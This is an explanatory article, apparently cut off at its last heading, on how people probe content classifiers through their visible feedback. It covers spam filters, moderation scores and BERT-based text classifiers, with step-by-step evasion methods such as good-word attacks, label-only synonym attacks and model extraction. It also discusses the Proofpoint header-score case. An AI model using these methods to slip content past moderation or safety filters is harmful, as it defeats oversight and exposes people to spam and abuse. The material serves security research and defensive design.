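# Adversarial probing of AI content classifiers through their visible feedback

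## What a content classifier tells the person it judges

A content classifier is a program that sorts text, images or messages into classes such as allowed and blocked. Examples include spam filters, comment moderators, AI-text detectors and the tone checkers in writing assistants. Most classifiers show the person whose content they classify some sign of the result, such as a bounced email, a warning, a percentage or a highlighted sentence. Any such sign is a feedback channel. Adversarial probing means submitting chosen inputs, known as queries, and observing the feedback channel to learn how the classifier decides.

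Much of the theory grew out of spam filtering. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought it unrealistic to assume, as earlier work had, that the spammer knew the filter perfectly. They asked what a spammer could learn by sending test messages and seeing which ones the filter labelled malicious.

### Scores, thresholds and a filter with four words

Most classifiers start by giving content a numerical score. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page for programmers, describes a spam detector that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. The detector labels an email as spam if its score is above a chosen value, called the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, both emails go to the spam folder; at 0.95, only the first does. Raising the threshold tends to produce fewer false positives (acceptable content that the classifier wrongly rejects) and more false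 negatives (spam that reaches the inbox). No threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless all spam scores higher than all legitimate email.

Content classifiers often misjudge text. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists test results for the company's free moderation classifier on thirteen categories of harmful text. The scores range from 0.950 for sexual content to 0.637 for threatening harassment, where 1 is perfect. The guide to a moderation plugin for the forum software Discourse says that, at the default settings, the standard model flags a post in which someone swears while telling a friend he loves him.

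Some filters calculate the score by addition. *Adjusting Rule Scores*, part of the documentation for the open-source spam filter SpamAssassin, describes rules that each carry a number of points. The filter adds up the points for every rule a message triggers and compares the sum with a threshold, 5.0 by default. Three exclamation marks in the subject line are worth roughly one point. Site owners can change the points, and a medical organisation will want fewer points for drug names than a mortgage broker does, so two servers running the same program may classify the same message differently.

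Suppose a filter gives "bonus" a weight of +3, "free" +2, "meeting" −2 and "minutes" −1.5, ignores all other words, and blocks any message whose total is above 2. "Free bonus" scores 5, so the filter blocks it. Adding "meeting" lowers the total to 3, which is still too high. Adding "minutes" as well lowers it to 1.5, and the message goes through.

If we ignore word order and repetition, the four words allow sixteen different messages, including the empty one. The filter blocks four of them: "bonus" alone, "free bonus", and "free bonus" with either "meeting" or "minutes" but not both. "Free" alone scores exactly 2 and passes. The decision boundary separates those four messages from the other twelve. Lowd and Meek define this kind of classifier, called a linear classifier, by a list of weights *w* and a threshold *T*. A message *x* counts as malicious when *w · x* > *T*, and the distance |*w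 · x* − *T*| is the message's gap. "Free bonus" has a gap of 3. Adding "meeting" lowers its score by 2 and adding "minutes" lowers it by 1.5, so it needs both words to pass.

### The same feedback serves the honest sender and the spammer

If a gym receptionist emails members about a free bonus class, the four-word filter blocks the message, a false positive. She can see the block, so she tries again, mentioning that the class follows the members' meeting and attaching the minutes, and the email arrives. A spammer who sees the same block can make the same two additions and get the same result. The feedback channel does not distinguish the two senders. Strategic classification, the theory of classifiers whose subjects change their behaviour to get a better result, covers both cases.

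Operators have good reasons to show users some of what a classifier decides. An older SpamAssassin manual advises against automatically deleting suspected spam because "your users will complain". The Discourse plugin can check a post when its author tries to submit it and, if the toxicity score passes a set level, ask whether they are sure. It gets its scores from Perspective API, whose makers also published code for a tool that gives people feedback as they type. (The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.) Feedback during typing helps a writer who has lost their temper, but it also makes every edit a query to the classifier.

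### Feedback channels, from silence to a suggested rewrite

Here is what the sender of "free bonus" might see from the four-word filter under different designs, from the least revealing to the most.

| Feedback channel | What the sender sees | What the sender can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | Nothing, unless the sender can look into the receiving mailbox |
| Accepted or rejected | "Blocked" | The total is above the threshold |
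| Score | 5 | After the next edit, how far that edit moved the total |
| Highlighted passage | "bonus" marked in red | Which word to change first |
| Stated reason | "Reads like a promotional offer" | What sort of wording to avoid, including words not in this message |
| Suggested rewrite | "Minutes of the free bonus meeting" | A text that the filter accepts |

Researchers draw the main dividing line between the second and third rows. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) separates score-based attacks, which use the classifier's confidence, from decision-based attacks, which use only its final label. Feedback that gives only this label, such as "accepted" or "rejected", is label-only feedback.

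Some feedback channels exist by accident. A mail server that refuses a message returns a bounce so that the sender knows it never arrived, but the bounce also reveals the filter's judgement. Google's *Gmail SMTP errors and codes* lists separate bounce texts for suspicious content or links, an internet address with a very low reputation, a domain with a very low reputation, and a sender who failed authentication. Google publishes the list to help people fix delivery problems, such as a small business with a misconfigured server. A spammer can use the same text to work out whether rewriting the message might get it through.

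Spammers can also learn a filter's verdict when the filter tells the sender nothing. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, point out that a spammer can open a dummy account on a public email system, send the test messages there, and see whatever recipients see. This can include much more than the verdict. SpamAssassin's *What does X-Spam-Status mean?* explains a header line that also contains the total score, the threshold and the names of the tests that contributed.

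### Counting the answers in bits

One bit is the information needed to settle which of two equally likely possibilities is true. A classifier's answer with *n* possible values carries at most log₂ *n* bits. Label-only feedback has two values, so it carries at most 1 bit. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 has 101 values, so it carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7, bits.

These ceilings add up over repeated queries. *The Query Channel* (2026), a paper on the limits of explaining a model by masking parts of its input, proves that *T* queries convey at most *T* times the capacity of one, even when each query depends on earlier answers. Someone probing a filter can therefore distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible filters with ten yes/no answers, or 101² = 10,201 with two whole-number scores from 0 to 100.

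If a filter blocks one message in a hundred, the answer to a message picked at random carries only about 0.08 bits, out of a maximum of one, because the sender could have guessed it. Probers learn more from messages close to the decision boundary, where the answer could go either way. They can also use what they already know without making any queries. For example, most people would guess that office vocabulary helps a message get past a spam filter.

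The table above orders the types of feedback by usefulness, which the number of bits doesn't measure. A reason picked from a fixed list of thirteen categories carries at most 3.7 bits, fewer than the 0-to-100 score, but it shows what kind of thing needs changing. The suggested rewrite supplies the change itself, so the person no longer has to search for one.

Real services can return far more than a two-digit score. The guide to OpenAI's *Moderation* shows a response for one frame of a war film that contains an overall flag, thirteen yes/no category flags and thirteen scores, with violence at 0.8599265510337075. Sixteen decimal places can hold about 53 bits, though the last digits probably don't help anyone find a boundary. The response goes to the developer of an app or website, who sets the policy and decides how much of the response the user sees. OpenAI warns developers that policies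 based on the scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model. These upgrades would also make a prober's notes out of date.

### Correcting, evading and copying

Whether a classifier gives too much feedback depends on what the person receiving it wants. Someone correcting an honest mistake wants to get acceptable content through. The mistake may be the writer's, as with a comment that came out ruder than intended, or the classifier's, as with the receptionist's false positive.

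Evasion means changing an input so that the classifier accepts it, while keeping its substance the same. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) stresses that disguised malware must still do its damage. If an attacker swaps a command that writes a file for one that reads a file, the program may get past the detector, but it no longer does the same thing. Spam has a milder version of this problem. Deleting "bonus" from "free bonus" gets the message past the four-word filter in a single edit, but the message no longer advertises the bonus. Lowd and Meek handle this with a cost function, which assigns a number to each change to the message the spammer would ideally send. The number is higher for removing the product's name than for removing most other words.

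Model extraction means building a copy of the classifier from its answers. An attacker may want the copy itself, since a good classifier is expensive to make, or may use it to evade the original. NIST describes attackers who train a substitute model, develop attacks against it, and then use those attacks on the real target.

Copying a filter takes far more information than evading it, and how much it takes depends on whether the copy must match the filter's behaviour or its weights. For the four-word filter, sixteen yes/no answers, one for each possible message, are enough to reproduce its behaviour completely, but not to recover its weights. If each of the four weights and the threshold could be any multiple of 0.5 from −5 to 5, there would be 21⁵ possible filters, about 4.1 million, and identifying one of them would take about 22 bits. Sixteen yes/no answers supply at most 16 bits. A filter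 that gave "bonus" a weight of 3.5 instead of 3 would label all sixteen messages the same way, so someone who sees only labels could never tell the two filters apart. If the filter displayed exact scores, four one-word messages would reveal all the weights.

### One accepted text is enough

The spammer needed three queries to get "free bonus" past the filter: the original message, a version with "meeting" added, and a version with "minutes" added as well. Three yes/no answers carry at most 3 bits, so the spammer still knows little about the filter. The spammer can tell from the last answer that "minutes" has a negative weight, because adding it turned a blocked message into an accepted one. But the spammer can't tell whether "bonus" would pass by itself, or whether "meeting" helped, since the filter blocked the message both before and after the spammer added it.

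Lowd and Meek, who later tested their methods on spam filters, included this in their definition of success. They define the minimal adversarial cost as the lowest cost of any message that the classifier accepts. The adversary must find a message at that cost, or within a fixed factor of it, using a reasonable number of queries. If the spammer keeps both "free" and "bonus" and each added word has a cost of 1, the minimum for the four-word filter is 2, and exactly one message achieves it.

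Finding such a message can be easy even when mapping the classifier is impractical. For filters that look only at whether words are present or absent, Lowd and Meek proved that working out whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. They also give a method for these filters that always finds an accepted message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of words. Nelson and colleagues extended the argument to a broader family of classifiers, those whose accepted or rejected region is convex (a straight line between any two points of the region stays inside it). Reconstructing the boundary of such a classifier can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. Their search for an accepted input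 close to the attacker's original needs only polynomially many queries, for suitable measures of distance, and leaves the classifier "largely unspecified".

These results are about idealised opponents. Nelson and colleagues assume that the prober knows which features the classifier uses, can submit any combination of them, and faces a classifier that stays fixed. Even so, a prober can't always find an input that both evades the classifier and suits the prober's purpose well. Lowd and Meek describe a classifier that accepts just two inputs, one of which suits the prober much better than the other. A prober who knows only the worse input can find the better one only by luck or by trying an exponential number of candidates.

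According to NIST, recent evasion techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, including those that see only the classifier's labels. It adds that text is harder to work with because words are discrete and the altered text has to keep its meaning. Real attackers may not bother with such techniques. In a study NIST describes, Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial samples, made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring the images.

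## How a spam filter can be learned from which messages get through

A Bayesian spam filter learns its weights from email that people have sorted into spam and legitimate messages. In the simplest version, naive Bayes, a word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate email. If "meeting" appears in 1% of spam and 4% of legitimate email, its weight is log(0.01/0.04), or about −1.4. The filter then works like the four-word filter, but it may have weights for hundreds of thousands of words.

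A spam filter trained on one person's mail gives words weights that are specific to that person. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham, an early advocate of Bayesian filters, thought this would protect such filters, because a spammer would need words that are unusually common in the recipient's legitimate mail, such as friends' names or terms from work, and spammers had "no way of figuring out what they are".

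### Ten thousand emails to one inbox

In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming quotes this argument and describes a 2004 experiment that undercuts it, in which he attacked POPFile, an open-source Bayesian filter. He first added random words to a short spam message, with no feedback on what happened to it. POPFile let through only 0.04% of the altered messages.

To learn which messages got through, Graham-Cumming then put a web bug in each one, a remote image that the recipient's mail program fetches from the sender's server when it displays the email. Peters (2004) explained in *spam classification breaker*, a post to a mailing list for Python programmers, that the image's address can contain the recipient's email address, so the sender can tell who has looked at the message. Whenever a message got through, Graham-Cumming used its random words to train a second Bayesian system.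 After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past the filter, apparently including "Berkshire" and "Marriott". Peters guessed that the filter's owner had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott, and remarked that the words would not help spam get past his own filter.

A web bug is a remote image embedded in a message. If the mail program fetches the image, the sender can tell that the message got through. If it doesn't, the sender can't tell why, because the filter may have caught the message or the recipient may have deleted it unread.

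Graham-Cumming considers such attacks trivial to stop because mail programs can block remote images and servers can stop sending bounces and error messages. That seems right for a filter trained on one person's mail, since the spammer has no other way to see into the mailbox. These measures don't protect a filter that a public email service shares among its users, because the spammer can open an account there and see which test messages get through. A shared filter is also a better target because words that get past it work on everyone who uses it, while ten thousand test messages is a lot to send to reach one potential customer.

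An attacker can find some of the words without probing. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, also tried the uncommon words that appeared near his email address online. About 40% were "pure ham" (ham is slang for legitimate email), though this worked less well than probing. Peters had occasionally seen spammers attach an advertisement to a copy of something the recipient had posted on a public mailing list, which almost guarantees the right vocabulary. He doubted that this sold much, because people who open an apparent reply and find an advertisement are more likely to get angry than to buy.

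### Finding two messages that differ by one word

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek start from a message that the filter only just blocks. Adding one helpful word can then change the verdict, so each query tests one word. Adding random words to an ordinary spam message is slower, because the filter may block every version.

To find a message near the filter's decision boundary, the prober needs one spam message that the filter blocks and one legitimate message that it accepts. The prober starts with the legitimate message, removes the words that don't appear in the spam one at a time, then adds the spam's remaining words one at a time, submitting the message after each change. At some point the verdict changes from accepted to blocked. The versions just before and after that change differ by one word and lie on opposite sides of the boundary.

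Suppose the prober starts with the messages "meeting minutes" and "free bonus" on the four-word filter. Removing "meeting" and then "minutes" leaves an empty message, which scores 0 and passes. Adding "bonus" raises the score to 3, above the threshold of 2, so the filter blocks the message. The prober then tries "bonus meeting", which scores 1, and "bonus minutes", which scores 1.5. Both pass, so the prober knows that "meeting" and "minutes" each lower the score. Lowd and Meek call these "good words".

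The order in which the prober adds words matters. If the prober had added "free" before "bonus", the verdict would have flipped at "free bonus", which scores 5, and neither good word alone could have got that message through the filter. This can happen when the word that flips the verdict has a very large weight. According to Lowd and Meek, it is rare with large filters, and the prober can always start again from a different pair of messages.

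In the simplest version of the attack, called First-N, the prober goes through a dictionary, adds each word to the barely blocked message, and stops after finding *n* good words.

Best-N finds the *n* strongest good words from yes/no answers alone, using spammy words as counterweights. Suppose the filter also gives "today" a weight of +0.7. "Bonus today meeting" scores 1.7 and passes, but "bonus today minutes" scores 2.2 and doesn't, so "meeting" must be the stronger word. If at least *n* good words overcome a counterweight, the prober discards the rest. If fewer than *n* do, the prober keeps them and uses another counterweight to sort the others. The search ends when the prober has the best *n* words, or when ten counterweights in a row have made no difference.

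### What a shorter list costs

Lowd and Meek tested the attacks on two filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail volunteers had labelled as spam or legitimate. One filter used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, which also adds up weights but chooses them together so that their totals best predict the labels. Each filter had about 290,000 features. The researchers set both to block 10% of legitimate email, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes. At that setting, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter.

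The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through. The number of queries used to find those words is in brackets.

| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public text | 112 words (0) | 149 words (0) |
| First-N | 59 words (3,083) | 20 words (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 words (61,982) | 9 words (68,987) |

The researchers guessed words that were much more common in ordinary English than in an archive of spam. The table shows the best cases. News articles from 1987 gave the best list against naive Bayes and the worst against maximum entropy, where the spammer would have needed 735 words. Usenet posts from 1992 did the reverse. A spammer with no feedback wouldn't know which list to use. A spammer who just added the most common English words would have needed at least 845 of them. Random dictionary words made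 a message look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them.

The first few thousand queries shorten the list far more per query than the rest. Against the maximum entropy filter, First-N shortens the list by 129 words, using about 33 queries per word. Best-N shortens it by another 11 words, using nearly 5,900 queries per word. Lowd and Meek think that sending 100,000 test emails would be reasonable to get 10 million spam messages through, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

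The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than the naive Bayes filter but easier to fool. It gave some words very large weights, and its strongest good word moved a typical blocked message 63% of the way to getting through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When the researchers retrained the maximum entropy filter to favour smaller weights, each attack needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to attack than naive Bayes. They warn that reducing the weights further would make the filter less accurate when nobody is attacking it.

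### The cheapest disguise for one message

Adding words that a filter associates with legitimate mail gets spam through but may change a message more than necessary. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek look for a disguise that gets through with close to the smallest possible change, a task they call adversarial classifier reverse engineering.

Learning a filter this way is easiest when its features can vary continuously, such as the proportion of capital letters. The prober first finds a message just on the accepted side of the boundary by repeatedly halving the range in which one feature flips the verdict. Moving that feature one unit further from the boundary creates a gap of known size. The prober then runs a line search on each of the other features in turn, changing it in larger and larger steps until the verdict flips, then narrowing down where the flip happened. If a feature has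 to move four units to close the gap, its weight is a quarter of the first feature's weight.

Once the prober knows the relative weights, the best disguise changes only the feature that moves the score most per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek prove that the prober can find a disguise whose cost is within any chosen percentage of the minimum, and that the number of queries needed grows only slowly as that percentage shrinks.

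Words are harder to probe because each is either present or absent, and it can be hard even to tell whether a word matters. Suppose three words have weights of 3, 5 and 9, and a fourth has a weight of 0.5. If the threshold is a whole number, the fourth word can change the verdict only when the weights of the other words present add up to exactly the threshold. This can happen with a threshold of 12, since 3 + 9 = 12, but no combination adds up to 13, so with that threshold the fourth word never matters. For a long list of words, checking whether any combination adds up to the threshold is the subset sum problem, an NP-complete problem that Lowd and Meek use in their proof. Working out the sign of every weight is therefore hard too.

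Their method for words therefore looks for a good disguise without learning the weights. It starts with any accepted message and lists the changes that separate it from the message the spammer would ideally send. The prober undoes each change if the filter still accepts the result, then tries to replace any two remaining changes with a single new one. When neither step works, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, one of its changes would have to lower the spam score more than the two weakest current ones combined, and the prober would already have made that swap.

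On the four-word filter, a prober who wants to send "free bonus" and starts from "meeting minutes" ends up with "free", which leaves out the offer. The factor-of-two guarantee assumes that every change is equally bad for the sender, which isn't true for a spammer who is selling something.

Lowd and Meek tried the method on Hotmail data, with 23,000 dictionary words available to add or remove. A typical disguise changed 23 words for naive Bayes and 10 for maximum entropy. Half of the disguises changed at most 13.6% more words than the minimum needed for naive Bayes, and at most 16.7% more for maximum entropy. The worst changed 50% more, well within the 100% that the proof allows.

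Finding the disguise took a median of 261,000 queries for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy, and one naive Bayes run took almost 6.5 million. Using only the 1,000 most common words cut the medians to 25,000 and 10,000 but made the disguises slightly longer. All these figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs that never found a pair of messages on opposite sides of the boundary. The simulated spammer could change only the body of the email, and other features sometimes outweighed it. The researchers expected that a different starting pair would usually solve the problem.

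A bulk sender has little reason to use this method, which took 261,000 queries to disguise one message well. First-N took about 3,000 queries to find a list that gets half of all blocked spam past naive Bayes.

### Evading a filter without mapping its boundary

The line-search method copies the filter by learning every weight, then searches for a version of the spam that gets through. The search by Nelson and colleagues finds one without copying the filter. It works on any filter that adds up weights, because such a filter's blocked and accepted regions are both convex.

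If the blocked region is convex, the prober sets a limit on the total change to the message. For each feature, the prober submits one version with that feature raised as far as the limit allows and another with it lowered as far as the limit allows. If the filter blocks all these versions, it must also block every other message within the limit, because those messages lie between the blocked ones. Getting through therefore requires a change larger than the limit. If the filter accepts a version, a change of that size is enough. The prober then adjusts the limit and repeats the test, narrowing the range that contains the smallest change that gets through.

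With 1,000 features, each round takes at most 2,000 queries. Suppose a prober knows the size of the smallest change that gets a message past the filter to within a factor of 100, and wants a change within 10% of that minimum. This takes six rounds, or at most 12,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues also give a faster version and prove that, in the worst case, any method needs at least as many queries as there are features.

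The number of queries needed depends heavily on the shape of the accepted and blocked regions and on how the prober measures changes to the original message. If the accepted region is convex, the number of queries in the researchers' method grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of features. For 1,000 features, that suggests something like 10¹⁵ queries, which is impractical even though the growth is polynomial. If the blocked region is convex and the prober measures changes by straight-line distance, every method needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. A spammer also has to write an email that produces the chosen feature values, which the researchers describe as generally difficult.

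### Retraining the filter

Lowd and Meek considered several defences against good words. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can search the internet for ordinary paragraphs that contain good words. It could deliberately misclassify some messages, but they expected probers to compensate by sending more test messages. They found only frequent retraining effective, because the filter learns from spam that contains the good words and those words stop helping spam get through.

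To test this, they split 10,000 messages into two halves. They added good words to each spam message in one half until the filter let it through. If 100 words weren't enough, they restored the original message. They then retrained the filter on this half and the original 500,000 messages, duplicating the new messages to give them more weight. Finally, they attacked the retrained filter with the spam from the other half.

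Before retraining, naive Bayes blocked 63% less spam under First-N and 87% less under Best-N. The maximum entropy filter blocked 99.76% less under First-N and 99.94% less under Best-N. After retraining, the only loss was 0.15%, for maximum entropy under Best-N. In the other three cases, the retrained filter blocked slightly more spam under attack than the original had blocked without an attack. Retraining didn't reduce the amount of ordinary spam that the filters caught.

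The simulated spammer, however, never probes again. The attack on the second half used the same word lists that the filter had just been retrained against. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists, but that isn't guaranteed when First-N needs only a few thousand queries, many of which the spammer can send at once. The researchers also chose how often to duplicate the new messages by checking performance on test data, which may slightly inflate the results. They call the experiment preliminary and say it covers only "one plausible scenario".

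Retraining also requires someone to label the disguised messages as spam, which usually means some people have to receive them first. A filter that is instead retrained on its own verdicts lets spammers influence its training. Graham-Cumming tested such a filter by sending it spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word. Each message added a new word to the filter's spam vocabulary and slightly diluted the weight of the others. After 341,700 such messages, the share of real spam that the filter caught had fallen from 99.80% to just under 97%. He calls the attack impractical because it took all those extra messages to get 101 spam messages delivered.

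Training the filter to treat ordinary words as signs of spam may be a more serious problem. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. If spammers fill their messages with "meeting" and "minutes", a retrained filter may be more likely to block the gym receptionist's messages.

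### What the simulations leave out

In both Hotmail studies, the researchers trained their own filters and queried them directly instead of attacking Hotmail's live filter, so every test message got an immediate, correct answer and nobody noticed the probing. A real email provider might block the test account or change the filter halfway through. A spammer's sending server would also need a good enough reputation for the wording to matter. However, the researchers note that a spammer with some knowledge of the subject could use far fewer queries than their general methods do, for example by testing only words that already look promising.

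The filters were also simple: each word had a fixed weight, so a word that helped one message get through would help any other. Many newer text classifiers are neural networks in which a word's effect depends on its context, so a word that helps one message may not help another. Recent attacks therefore search separately for each text, and they usually replace its words with synonyms instead of adding new ones.

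*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) attacked several text classifiers using only their labels. Its method replaces random words with synonyms until the label changes. It then uses the remaining queries to restore original words and try other synonyms, focusing on the positions that have mattered most so far. One of the classifiers, based on the widely used language model BERT, sorted film reviews into positive and negative. With 50 queries per review, the method changed the label of 91% of short reviews while replacing 14% of the words. Rival label-only attacks had the same success rate, because all the attacks began with the same random replacements, but the rivals replaced 22% to 31% of the words.

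Many of these reviews no longer meant the same thing. The language model GPT-4o gave the original label to only 66% of the altered reviews, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered ones. Ten human volunteers gave the original label to 70% of reviews altered with a budget of 100 queries. If a rewritten review has become negative, a classifier that calls it negative is correct. Longer reviews, averaging 215 words, kept their meaning more often. With 400 queries each, Guo and colleagues changed the classifier's label for 87% of them by replacing about 4% of the words, and GPT-4o still gave 92% of the altered reviews their original label.

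*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) changes much less of the text. It searches for a small group of words that keeps the classifier's label the same even when the method hides other words at random, then replaces words in that group. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", it picks "great" and "character". With 100 queries per text, it fooled classifiers based on BERT between 9.7% and 47.5% of the time, depending on the kind of text. Against a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5, a newer language model, it succeeded between 3.9% and 46.2% of the time.

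On Yelp reviews, Liang and colleagues succeeded 9.7% of the time against BERT, while Guo and colleagues succeeded 97% of the time. Guo's team allowed twice as many queries, but it also replaced 8% of the words instead of 1%. A success rate for this kind of attack is hard to interpret without the amount of text changed and a check that the meaning survived.

These budgets are much smaller than the 3,083 queries that First-N needed, but each search disguises only one text. That is enough for a spammer who sends the same text to a million people. Spam may also be easier to disguise than a film review, since the sender can add any amount of irrelevant text as long as the offer remains.

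People who want to examine a classifier can use the same kind of access. *Label Forensics* (2025) describes an investigator who sees only a classifier's labels and submits sentences, some written by a language model, to work out what the labels mean. Retraining the classifier would make both the investigator's findings and the spammer's word list out of date. How much retraining would help against synonyms chosen afresh for each text is less clear, because Liang and colleagues did not test this.

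## An email filter that printed its scores in message headers

Every email has a header, a block of technical lines that mail programs normally hide. Proofpoint, which filters email for other organisations, recorded its spam scores in a header line called X-Proofpoint-Spam-Details. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, published code that uses these scores for "creating a copy-cat model for abuse". The two security researchers had presented the work in *42* (2019), a talk at the security conference DerbyCon on 7 September.

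The finding entered a public catalogue of security flaws the following March. The entry, NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), describes an attacker who builds a copy of the filter from the header scores, then uses the copy to write emails that score better.

### A bounce with a score in it

An outsider can't normally read a message's header after the filter has processed it, but Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) describes how a bounce message can reveal the scores. If a prober writes to a made-up address at a company that uses Proofpoint, the filter scores the message, adds the scores to the header and passes the message to the company's own mail server. The server finds no such recipient and sends back a bounce that includes the header, so the prober gets the spam scores and no employee sees the test message.

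According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which is based on a case study by the security organisation MITRE, the researchers copied the filter by training a neural network to predict one of the scores in the header from the words in a message, ignoring their order. They chose the score called "mlxlogscore" because it was correlated with the others. It generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer messages, so each answer could carry up to 10 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a yes/no verdict.

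They then searched the copy for the words that affected its predictions most, which they could do on their own computer without sending Proofpoint any more messages. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" were associated with good scores, and "software", "99" and "unsub" with bad ones.

Neither the researchers' description of their code nor the catalogue entry states how many emails they collected or how closely the copy matched the filter. The accounts also differ on what the copy achieved. According to PromptRiskDB and the AI vulnerability database AVID (2023), the researchers got malicious emails past the live filter. NIST's entry mentions only better scores, "with a goal of delivering malicious emails". Better scores would show that the copy had learned something real about the filter, but wouldn't prove that any malicious emails reached an inbox.

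### What Proofpoint's reply answers

Proofpoint accepts that the flaw affects every version of its Email Protection product. It rates the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10, the same figure as in MITRE's record. The rating reflects a small loss of confidentiality and no other harm. Proofpoint's version also includes standard codes indicating that the report is confirmed and that a working exploit exists. The dispute is therefore about how much the copy helps a spammer.

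Proofpoint says that mlxlogscore is an interim score within MLX, its older spam detection engine, and that the product doesn't use it directly to block spam. A better mlxlogscore therefore may not always get a message delivered, but the score can still be a good guide for a spammer if the final result tends to follow it.

Proofpoint also updates its spam rules every five minutes, so a copy starts to go out of date almost immediately. How quickly it becomes useless depends on what the updates change, which Proofpoint doesn't specify. If most updates target new spam campaigns, a word like "asset" might keep its value for months. A prober who can still see the scores can collect new ones and retrain the copy.

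Proofpoint's strongest argument is that the "vast majority" of its customers use MLX alongside a newer engine, the Stateful Composite Scoring Service. The newer engine updates in real time and scores messages differently for each recipient, so words learned from bounces may not help against a particular employee's filter. Graham hoped personal filters would provide this protection. Customers who use only MLX don't have it, and Proofpoint doesn't report testing the researchers' emails against the two engines together.

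Proofpoint adds that MLX detects only spam, while other parts of its products look for viruses and malware. That limits the damage an attacker could do with a copy of MLX, but spam that carries no malware can still be harmful.

The reply recommends that customers turn on recipient verification, which prevents the revealing bounces by stopping mail for nonexistent addresses before it reaches their mail server. People with a real inbox behind the filter can still read the scores on messages they receive, unless the customer also takes the optional step of removing the header line. If a customer removes the header but leaves recipient verification off, a prober may still learn the verdict from a bounce, which shows that the filter let the message through to the server.

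Removing the header addresses the finding more directly than the arguments about updates and newer engines do, because it takes away the data needed to build the copy. According to Proofpoint, customers mostly use the header to see scores in other services, and removing it doesn't make the filter less effective. The header is therefore an example of a general weakness described in PromptRiskDB's *Discover AI Model Outputs*, in which a system exposes outputs that it doesn't need in order to work but that attackers can learn from.

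Both fixes are settings that each customer has to change. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, expected this to become common, because vendors often can't fully repair a flaw in a machine learning system and have to leave users to manage the risk. The Proofpoint leak was easier to fix than the flaws they have in mind, though, because hiding the scores doesn't require retraining the filter.

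### Working out the weights from five scores

A score lets an attacker measure the effect of a change to a message even when the verdict stays the same. In *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Pearce and Severi (2021) rank the outputs an attacker might see, calling a label "good", a score "better", and a score for every class "best". They also list Proofpoint's headers among the places to look for scores.

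In 2006, MLX worked much like a larger version of the four-word filter. Sharma and Lewis, two Proofpoint employees, wrote in *Exploiting Spammer's Tactics of Obfuscations for Better Corporate Level Spam Filtering* that it learned a weight for each feature by logistic regression, which adds up weights and converts the total into a probability. Its features included images and technical details as well as words, so a copy trained only on words would have missed part of what the filter used. MLX may have changed by 2019.

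If *p* is the probability that a message is spam, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). In logistic regression, the natural logarithm of the odds, known as the log-odds, equals the sum of the weights plus a constant. Suppose that the four-word filter displays a probability and that its constant is −2, so that it blocks anything above 50%:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = total − 2

"Free bonus" has a total of 5, so its log-odds are 3 and the filter displays 95%. Adding "meeting" lowers the display to 73%, or log-odds of about 1, so "meeting" must have a weight of about −2. This wouldn't be visible from the verdicts alone, since the filter blocks both messages.

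The filter has five unknown numbers (four weights and a constant), so a prober needs five queries. The log-odds of the empty message equal the constant. Subtracting the constant from the log-odds of a one-word message gives that word's weight. The estimates are close even though the filter shows only whole percentages.

| Message | Displayed probability | Log-odds | Estimated weight | True weight |
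|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 12% | −1.99 | | |
| bonus | 73% | 0.99 | 2.99 | 3 |
| free | 50% | 0.00 | 1.99 | 2 |
| meeting | 2% | −3.89 | −1.90 | −2 |
| minutes | 3% | −3.48 | −1.48 | −1.5 |

The queries must be independent, meaning the prober can't calculate the answer to one from the answers to the others. For example, replacing "minutes" with "free bonus" wouldn't work. The log-odds of "free bonus" are those of "free" plus those of "bonus" minus those of the empty message, so the query would add no information, and the weight of "minutes" would remain unknown.

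Making an exact copy of a filter with *d* features takes *d* + 1 queries, which the prober can send all at once because none depends on an earlier answer. A filter as large as the Hotmail ones would take about 290,000 queries, but a spammer could rank 3,000 promising words with 3,001.

### Copying models on Amazon and BigML

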